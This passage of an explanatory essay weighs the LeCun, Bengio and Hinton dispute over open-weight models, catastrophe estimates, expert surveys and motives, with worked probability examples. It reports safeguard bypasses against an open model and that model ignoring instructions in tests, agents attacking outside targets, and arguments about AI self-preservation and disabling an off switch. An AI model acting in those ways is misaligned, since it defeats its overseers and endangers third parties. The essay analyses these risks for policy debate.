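In his essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio accepted that open science and open-source software have brought great benefits and will generally continue to do so. He also thought that open models were useful for safety research while their capabilities were too limited to cause a catastrophe. But he objected to publishing a system without first weighing the dangers, especially once AI approaches human level. He thought anyone who believes in democracy should want elected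 governments, rather than company heads, to decide where to draw the line.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, lists similar considerations without recommending a policy. It describes large benefits for research and commerce, especially for people with few resources. But it also notes that nobody can recall open models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

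LeCun and Bengio agree about most of the models published today, but disagree about the most capable ones and about who should judge them. LeCun's fear of concentrated power applies to governments too, and the American block on Fable and Mythos 5 shows that an elected government may restrict access in its national interest. Bengio's answer works better if several countries agree on the rules, but that would be much harder to arrange.

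### Attackers, defenders and a short calculation

LeCun told Griffiths in 2023 that people with good intentions outnumber people with bad ones and are better funded. Whether this is enough depends on how many attacks succeed and how much damage a single attack can do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives each of N people a probability p of causing a disaster. If they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

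1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 people each have a 0.1 percent probability of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. If defences stop a share s of the attempts, each person's probability falls from p to p × (1 − s). The table shows the effect.

| People | Attempts stopped | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 63 percent |
| 1,000 | 90 percent | 10 percent |
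| 1,000 | 99 percent | 1 percent |
| 100,000 | 99 percent | 63 percent |

LeCun can cite the third row, where good defences remove nearly all the danger, while Bengio can cite the last, where a hundred times as many people have the means and the danger returns to its original level. Even the 1 percent risk is reassuring only if it does not recur. If the same 1,000 people had the same chance every year, the probability of a disaster within 50 years would be about 39 percent.

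Having more defenders matters only if they stop a larger share of attempts, since the formula does not include the number of defenders itself. How much that share rises depends on the kind of attack.

Software is the area that most favours defenders, because a defender with the same model as an attacker can look for the same flaws, and a fix can be copied to millions of computers at almost no cost. The many defenders can then protect everyone, as LeCun expects. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead Meta's work on AI security, argues that AI has so far favoured defenders, according to ChinaTalk. But he also expects governments to retrain open models such as GLM into "billion-dollar cyber weapons". Owners also have to install the fixes, and a hospital or waterworks may run old software for years.

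Fraud is harder to prevent, but society can survive thousands of successful frauds and learn from them, so defences that stop 99 percent of attempts are very good. Defences with that success rate are much less adequate against an attack that only has to succeed once.

Biological weapons may be such a case. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, as an example of how slow defence is even when it goes well. A billion well-meaning people with the same model would still have to wait for factories to make the vaccine. Other defences work earlier. Companies that sell DNA can check orders, for example, and an attacker still needs laboratory skill. These are the layers of protection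 Mitchell had in mind, and governments can strengthen them whether or not models are open.

An AI system that seeks control for itself would be a different problem, because no vaccine or software patch would stop it. Even if LeCun is right that a specialised defensive AI would defeat such a system, releasing its weights would let anyone run and modify it, so defenders would have to defeat every copy.

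The calculation also leaves out what people could do without the open model. Researchers call the risk added by the model marginal risk, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* offers a framework for estimating it relative to closed models and existing technology. If search engines and closed models already gave each of the 1,000 people a 0.09 percent chance of causing a disaster, raising that chance to 0.1 percent would increase the total risk by only about 4 percentage points, from 59 to 63 percent. If each person's chance without the open model were 0.01 percent, the release would add about 54 points.

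Early evidence suggested that open weights added little risk. By May 2024, researchers who had reviewed the evidence with colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere had found very little to suggest that open LLMs helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did (Princeton Engineering, 2024). In one widely discussed study of biological risk, for example, the information people got from open models was also on Wikipedia. LeCun was right about the models of that time, but the finding is weak evidence about models that can carry out an attack instead of only describing one.

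### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are now only a few months behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and about as well on longer simulated attacks as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. That is a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

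The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results, matching GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on overall ability. A few months still make a large difference at the current pace. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a model that trails by four to seven months can finish tasks about half to a quarter as long as the leading models can.

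This gap gives defenders a head start. Claude Mythos Preview could build complete attacks on software by itself. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to it so that they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model, and they found more than 10,000 in critical software. The head start is shrinking, and it is useful only if people fix the flaws before it ends.

It also weakens the case for closing models in one country alone. If an equally capable open model appears in another country a few months later, the restriction has only delayed the danger. In June, Uren (2026) took this view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Uren interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious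 people. Amodei acknowledges the difficulty and says safety testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the most important test case so far. Z.ai published the model's scores on tests of hacking ability, then held back the weights for two weeks while chosen security partners evaluated it. The table combines Z.ai's results, as reported by Baptista and Chen in August, with a comparison from Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

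| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws in code | 84.5 percent | 83.8 percent (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4 percent | 78.0 percent (Mythos 5) |
| Attack-building tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 (Mythos 5) |
| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| Working attacks in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |

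GLM-5.3 is therefore about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them, and extra time helps it less. That balance is fairly good for defenders, who mostly need to find flaws, although they also build attacks to check how serious a flaw is. GLM-5.3 had almost caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in the spring.

On 29 September Anthropic published a warning about GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 had significantly increased what malicious people can do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

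Anthropic sells a competing product, but other testers had similar findings about the model's abilities. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

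Better safeguards would stop careless or unskilled users, but a determined attacker could retrain the model to remove the safeguards, so the bypass rates matter less than they seem to. The only sure way for Z.ai to keep the model from skilled attackers was not to publish it.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. But attackers seldom announce which tools they use, and developers receive no record of how a downloaded model is used, so investigators could easily miss its part in an attack. A month is also a short time to plan a serious attack. A year without an attributed attack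 would be much stronger evidence for Lambert's point.

Some experts favour a compromise called staged release, in which a developer keeps a model closed at first and opens it gradually as evidence of its safety accumulates. Z.ai's two-week delay was a very short version of this. A longer delay would give software companies more time to fix flaws, but it would do little about biological weapons unless governments used the time to build defences. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that later users have less to unlock. This seems more promising against biological weapons than against hacking, because a model that writes software well will probably also be good at finding flaws in it.

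### The charge of "medieval obscurantism"

In the summer of 2026, the quarrel over open models turned into an argument about motives. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones, had just alarmed Silicon Valley. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect large companies from competition.

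Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and dozens of other companies joined Meta in publishing the letter in defence of open weights. OpenAI signed it too, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Amodei responded to the letter in a statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and limits on selling advanced chips to China. He also wants action against large-scale distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said tests before release should settle such questions.

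On 22 November, LeCun shared a video of Amodei testifying to Congress and accused him on X of exaggerating the dangers of AI "since GPT-2" so that governments would make open models illegal and he would stay in control. LeCun called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to "the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic". He also called effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, a messianic cult that "basically owns Anthropic". Amodei had not replied publicly by 25 November, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

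凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026) traces the video, which was more than three years old, to a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 25 July 2023, where Bengio and Russell also testified. Amodei told the senators that a company that controls a model can monitor its use, withdraw a user's access and change what the model is willing to do. Once someone releases a model in an uncontrolled way, he said, "it's entirely out of your hands". This accurately describes open weights, and LeCun's reply addressed Amodei's motives rather than the accuracy of his statement.

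LeCun has a better case on GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a vice-president of research, withheld the full version of that model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Cornell researchers later scored the credibility of its writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, and a version half its size that OpenAI had already released scored 6.72. Withholding the full model had therefore provided very little protection. However, a false alarm about a model that wrote plausible news stories is weak evidence about the risk from one that can break into computers.

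Amodei's denial doesn't fully answer LeCun either. A testing requirement could keep the most capable open models from being published, even though it isn't a ban on open models as a category. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a sensible tester would have to judge it without them, while a closed model could pass with its filters in place. Open models would then reach the test's limit before closed ones. Amodei would say this reflects a real difference in risk, and LeCun would say it gives closed companies what they want. Both could be right, since a rule can reduce a danger and also benefit the company that asked for it.

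### Why the other disagreements matter here

LeCun's case for open weights is strongest if his other views about AI are right. If LLMs are a dead end, the models that people publish now are useful tools with limited powers, and restricting them reduces competition and independence for little gain in safety. LeCun is also confident that AI will not wipe out humanity, as he repeated to Forlini in October. If he is right, a few companies' control of information is the larger danger almost by default. The case is weaker if models will soon have dangerous capabilities. That could happen even if LeCun is right about LLMs, because a model does not need human-level intelligence to help someone attack a power grid.

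Publishing weights also undermines two of his other reassurances. He expects engineers to correct machines as faults appear, but they cannot correct copies that belong to other people. His guardrails would not be secure either, because anyone who downloads the whole system can set a guardrail's weight to zero, so a safe design would protect people only from users who left it unchanged.

LeCun could answer that most people would leave the guardrails on, and that their machines would restrain those without guardrails. This argument again depends on weighing attackers against defenders, but with far more capable machines on both sides. Bengio and Hinton would still ask what happens if a single altered copy wins. LeCun's research aims at human-level AI. If it succeeds, publishing the result safely would require either guardrails that nobody can remove or defences that work against every altered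 copy, and nobody has built either.

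## How much weight to give each expert

Few people can judge for themselves whether guardrails would hold or whether a machine would resist being switched off, so most have to decide how far to trust experts who disagree. Hinton wrote on X that by calling the risk of a takeover tiny, LeCun gave his own opinion great weight and the opinions of many equally qualified experts very little. LeCun answered that those experts' assumptions are wrong.

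### What the disagreement is evidence of

Hinton argues that when two people with similar training look at similar evidence and disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, and each should allow for the possibility that the mistake is theirs. He has applied this to his estimate of the risk, telling METR in June 2024 that his own impression was that it was above 50 percent, but that he settled on 10 to 20 percent after taking other people's views into account.

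LeCun is right that opinions aren't votes. If three accountants all use the wrong exchange rate, their agreement is worth nothing to someone who has spotted the error. LeCun has also said which assumptions he rejects. In a post VentureBeat quoted in 2023, he said some technology leaders wrongly expect superhuman AI very soon and assume it will be just like the LLMs of the day.

But LeCun could be wrong to reject the assumptions behind the concern. If the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent when those assumptions are right and zero when they are wrong, someone who is 95 percent sure they are wrong should still put the risk at 0.75 percent. To get down to 0.01 percent, a figure LeCun has given, that person would have to be 99.93 percent sure. Few people are entitled to that much confidence about a technology that does not exist yet, which is essentially Hinton's complaint.

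### What each man has said about the odds

AI researchers call such an estimate a "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The table lists the main figures that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have given in public.

| Who | Date | Estimate | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | July 2023 | About 20 percent that "it turns out catastrophic" | Not stated |
| LeCun | December 2023 | Below 1 percent | Not stated |
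| LeCun | April 2024 | Below 0.01 percent, less likely than an asteroid wiping people out | Not stated |
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10 to 20 percent that AI wipes out humanity | 30 years |
| Hinton | April 2025 | 10 to 20 percent that AI takes control | Not stated |
| LeCun | May 2026 | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Not stated |
| Hinton | September 2026 | 10 percent that AI kills everyone is "not an unreasonable estimate" | 10 years |

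Hinton gave the latest figure after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The BBC asked Hinton whether the chance of that within ten years was above 10 percent. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) states that he put it at over 10 percent, but his quoted words are more cautious. He called 10 percent not unreasonable, then added, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate."

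The 2026 figure is close to the low end of his earlier range but covers a much shorter time. A risk of 10 percent per decade comes to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, over 30 years. His December 2024 estimate to BBC Radio 4, which Madhyamam reported, works out at only 3.5 to 7 percent per decade. He may have become considerably more worried, but his own comments suggest that the numbers are too rough to compare. In the 2025 interview he called his figure a "wild guess" and would say only that the chance of takeover was above 1 percent and below 99, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

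Bengio based his estimate on a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than 50 percent chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Those figures multiply to more than 25 percent, but his estimate was lower, presumably because he allowed for some such attacks failing. By October 2025 he was putting less weight on the exact number. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that extinction would be so bad that even a 1 percent chance of it was unacceptable.

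LeCun's comparison with nuclear war, quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), is a much weaker claim than his 2024 figure of below one in ten thousand. Someone who thinks a nuclear holocaust has a 5 percent chance this century could agree with the comparison and still put the AI risk at 1 percent. LeCun also said that any such estimate is a wild guess, which is hard to reconcile with claiming to know that the risk is so low.

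One problem is that people use the same number for different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or some other catastrophe, and that many experts give no time span. People can also use a number to express a mood. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory, although hardly anyone would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

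### Three estimates and several averages

Suppose that someone trusts the three men equally and takes 0.01, 10 and 20 percent as rough versions of their views. The plain average is 10 percent. Another common method averages the odds instead. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so the three estimates become odds of 0.0001, 0.111 and 0.25. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

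(0.0001 × 0.111 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 0.014

That is a probability of about 1.4 percent, one-seventh of the simple average. In the next table, the estimates of 10 and 20 percent stay the same and only the lowest one changes.

| Lowest estimate | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10.3 percent | 6.1 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 10.0 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 0.0001 percent | 10.0 percent | 0.3 percent |
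| Zero | 10.0 percent | Zero |

The plain average barely changes if the sceptic's estimate drops from one in a hundred to one in a million. The geometric mean falls sharply, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero regardless of the other estimates.

The choice of method depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the three has the right picture of AI and nobody knows which, the plain average is correct, because each picture has a one in three chance of applying. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are reading the same evidence with some error. It also doubles the combined odds when new evidence doubles everyone's odds, which the plain average does not do. The pioneers' dispute looks more like a choice between rival pictures, which favours the plain average. Even 1.4 percent, however, is above the level that Bengio called unacceptable.

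Hinton adjusts his public estimate to allow for other people's views, including views like LeCun's, so averaging it with LeCun's estimate counts those views twice. Using 50 percent for Hinton instead, the low end of his unadjusted impression, raises the plain average to 23 percent and the geometric mean to 2.8 percent.

### Why three opinions count for fewer than three

Averaging several opinions helps because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. The mistakes of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are unlikely to be independent. They worked together for decades, read much the same research and watched the same models improve. If the errors of n experts have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

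n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, three experts are worth 1.5. A thousand are worth just under two, so polling more people from the same field soon stops helping.

This discount applies mostly to what the experts agree on. Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds in 2023 after seeing the same systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent conclusions would be. They and LeCun all expect machines to surpass people eventually. They could be right, but all three committed their careers to neural networks when few others believed in them, and they may share a tendency to expect too much of the technology. LeCun's dissent is informative because he knows what Hinton and Bengio know and still disagrees, which suggests that this knowledge alone doesn't compel their conclusion.

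### What surveys of researchers have found

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey in October 2023 and published it in 2024. All 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

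About 15 percent of the people Grace's team approached took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concerns that the survey was biased towards alarm. Such a bias could have a large effect. If the other 85 percent would have given an average estimate of 2 percent, the mean for everyone would have been about 4 percent. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that her team worked hard to reduce this kind of bias, and that its response rate was much better than the 4 percent of a larger survey by University College London.

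Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what 3,718 researchers wrote when UCL asked them, "What worries you most about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The two surveys are compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because a researcher can believe that extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

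Small changes in how a question is worded can matter more than which experts answer it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that Grace's respondents gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but a date more than 69 years later for the automation of all jobs. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, and 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". People are evidently poor at putting numbers on very unlikely events, so the gap between 0.01 percent and 1 percent may come partly from the form of the question.

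The newest figures come from people who chose to attend events about the risk. Only 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit in February 2026, and their median estimate was 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average of about 50 percent before the speakers began. Neither group is representative of AI researchers, and nobody has published a survey of the whole field on this question since the agent incidents of July 2026.

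### Whether the field divides along the same lines

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed researchers about the reasons behind their views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Several of the survey's statements closely match the pioneers' dispute.

| Statement | Agreed | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
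| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27 percent | Hinton |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51 percent | Hinton and Bengio |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37 percent | LeCun |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 percent | LeCun |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43 percent | LeCun |
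| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 percent | Hinton and Bengio |

Researchers disagree on the same points, but they do not split evenly into one group that shares all of Hinton's opinions and another that shares all of LeCun's. They leaned towards LeCun on present methods and towards Hinton on self-preservation. At least a fifth must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Field did not ask about open weights.

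He found that answers clustered around two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own. Reading a short article about AI safety changed few minds.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21 percent of his respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Those who knew it less well were more likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. It may also be that worry leads to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Unfamiliarity also wouldn't explain the scepticism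 of LeCun, who argued with Russell about instrumental convergence in 2019.

Experts who are concerned about existential risk face a similar criticism. The safety researchers in the survey knew somewhat less about the technical side of machine learning than the other participants. But there were only about ten of them, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the study, so the result is weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

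### Money, jobs and accusations of bad faith

When experts disagree this much, people look for hidden reasons. In autumn 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. Hinton replied on X that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the idea of a Big Tech conspiracy.

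Hinton no longer has an employer that would gain from regulation, which is a good defense of his own motives. It does not clear AI companies of self-interest, since they can still exaggerate a danger that he sincerely fears.

LeCun replied to Ng that "at least *one*" big company was releasing open models and not lying about existential risk, meaning Meta, where he worked. He then said that lying was "a big word" he had not used, and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong. The Decoder later reported a harsher post, in which LeCun wrote that Amodei feared AI but kept building it, so he was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex".

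By October 2026 LeCun had settled on delusion as the explanation for Amodei's views, telling Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and "crazy". He also said that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism. He called the movement "super toxic" and said that its followers inside AI laboratories were paranoid. As evidence of Amodei's ties to it, he cited the marriage of Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two charities close to the movement. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says that its staff hold a range of views.

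The charges of delusion and dishonesty conflict, because someone who is deluded about the danger is not lying about it. In the same interview, LeCun called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". That would make sales an odd motive for them, although a company could still hope they lead to rules that hurt its rivals.

Coxon's resignation revived the argument. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the messages from Anthropic's staff could be "PR and marketing" before the AI companies' stock market debuts, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon had written that it was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people expressed more fear in private than in the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Michael I. Jordan, a machine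 learning pioneer who supervised Bengio's postdoctoral work at MIT, told Cerf (2026) in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that young people who resign feel virtuous, already have their stock options and know they will attract attention.

The pioneers have interests too. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, which released open models while he defended openness. His current company, AMI Labs, needs investors to believe that LLMs are a dead end. According to Capacity, he advises people not to listen to chief executives because they have "a vested interest" in the power of what they sell. The same caution applies to him as chairman of AMI Labs. Bengio's LawZero is a non-profit, so he has no shares to sell, but it depends on donors who take the danger seriously, including the Future of Life Institute. Hinton has the weakest financial motive of the three, but he has a public role that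 he would lose if he changed his mind.

A motive bears on whether a speaker is sincere. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is an even chance a chief executive believes AI is dangerous. If he would warn the public 90 percent of the time if he believed it and 60 percent of the time if he didn't, his warning raises the chance that he believes it only to 60 percent. If an employee with the same even chance of believing it would resign in protest 30 percent of the time if she did and 1 percent of the time if she didn't, her resignation raises the chance to 97 percent. A warning is therefore better evidence of belief when it goes against the speaker's interests. By this test, most of the people now warning about AI are probably sincere. Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that staff at AI companies and at AISI had sought counselling or taken time off because of their fears.

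An expert's motives are a reason to check claims that rest on evidence only the expert can see, such as a company's private test results. They are not evidence about whether the expert is right, and sincere people can still be wrong. Anyone can check the argument that a machine gains by disabling its off switch, whoever pays the person who makes it. LeCun's arguments also stayed the same after he left Meta.

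### What the founders of deep learning are qualified to judge

A Turing Award for deep learning is good evidence that someone understands how neural networks learn and which ideas might improve them. The risk of extinction from AI also depends on computer security, biology, how governments behave and how companies compete. Nobody is an expert in all of these, and nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI.

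LeCun makes this argument himself about jobs. In April 2026 he said that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market, and that even leaders in AI are not qualified to predict employment, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). Employment forecasts can at least draw on economists' studies of earlier revolutions. If a career in AI does not qualify someone to make those forecasts, it can hardly qualify them to rule out extinction.

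Access to new models matters as well as training. Bengio said in September 2026 that scientists at the leading laboratories often notice risks months before a model's release, and that people should take their views very seriously, as JRJ reported. None of the three pioneers now has the daily access those scientists have. Jordan objects that many of the young people at these companies have never built products for ordinary users. Both points could be true, since someone can see a new ability early and still misjudge its effects on the world.

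Predictions about AI progress are one of the few ways to test the pioneers' judgement. The table compares some that had a date or a clear test.

| Who and when | Prediction | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years, perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still need radiologists |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No LLM will learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | LLMs soon answered such questions |
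| Bengio, 2023 | The missing ingredients for reasoning may take a few years or decades | Reasoning models arrived fifteen months later |
| LeCun, 2023 | Autoregressive LLMs will disappear within five years | They still lead, with eighteen months left |
| Bengio, October 2025 | Major risks may appear in five to ten years, possibly sooner | Agents attacked outside targets nine months later |
| Hinton, December 2025 | AI will become able to replace many more workers in 2026 | Agents improved greatly at freelance work but still fail most projects |

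LeCun has repeatedly underestimated what models can learn from text, although he has been right about how slowly household robots would come. Hinton made the opposite mistake about radiologists. He judged the technology fairly well but ignored everything else that radiologists do, so people should be careful when he predicts what will happen from what a machine can do. Bengio's record looks best, partly because he gives wide ranges that are hard to get wrong. All three were right about the largest question, whether neural networks would work. VentureBeat notes that as late as 2022, Hinton and LeCun both rejected the claim that deep learning had "hit a wall".

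The record favours Hinton and Bengio over LeCun on how fast LLMs will improve, but it is a much poorer guide to whether AI will cause extinction. Epoch AI found that a group of forecasters had made mostly accurate predictions of 2025's results on tests related to AI research. Three quarters of that group gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Being worried evidently did not stop them from forecasting well, but predicting the next year's test scores accurately does not show that they are right about that risk.

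Waiting will not settle the disagreement either, unless a catastrophe happens. People have a 90 percent chance of surviving the next decade if Hinton's estimate of 10 percent is right, and a 99.99 percent chance if LeCun's 0.01 percent is right. Someone who starts out thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should be only 53 percent confident in LeCun's after ten years without a catastrophe.
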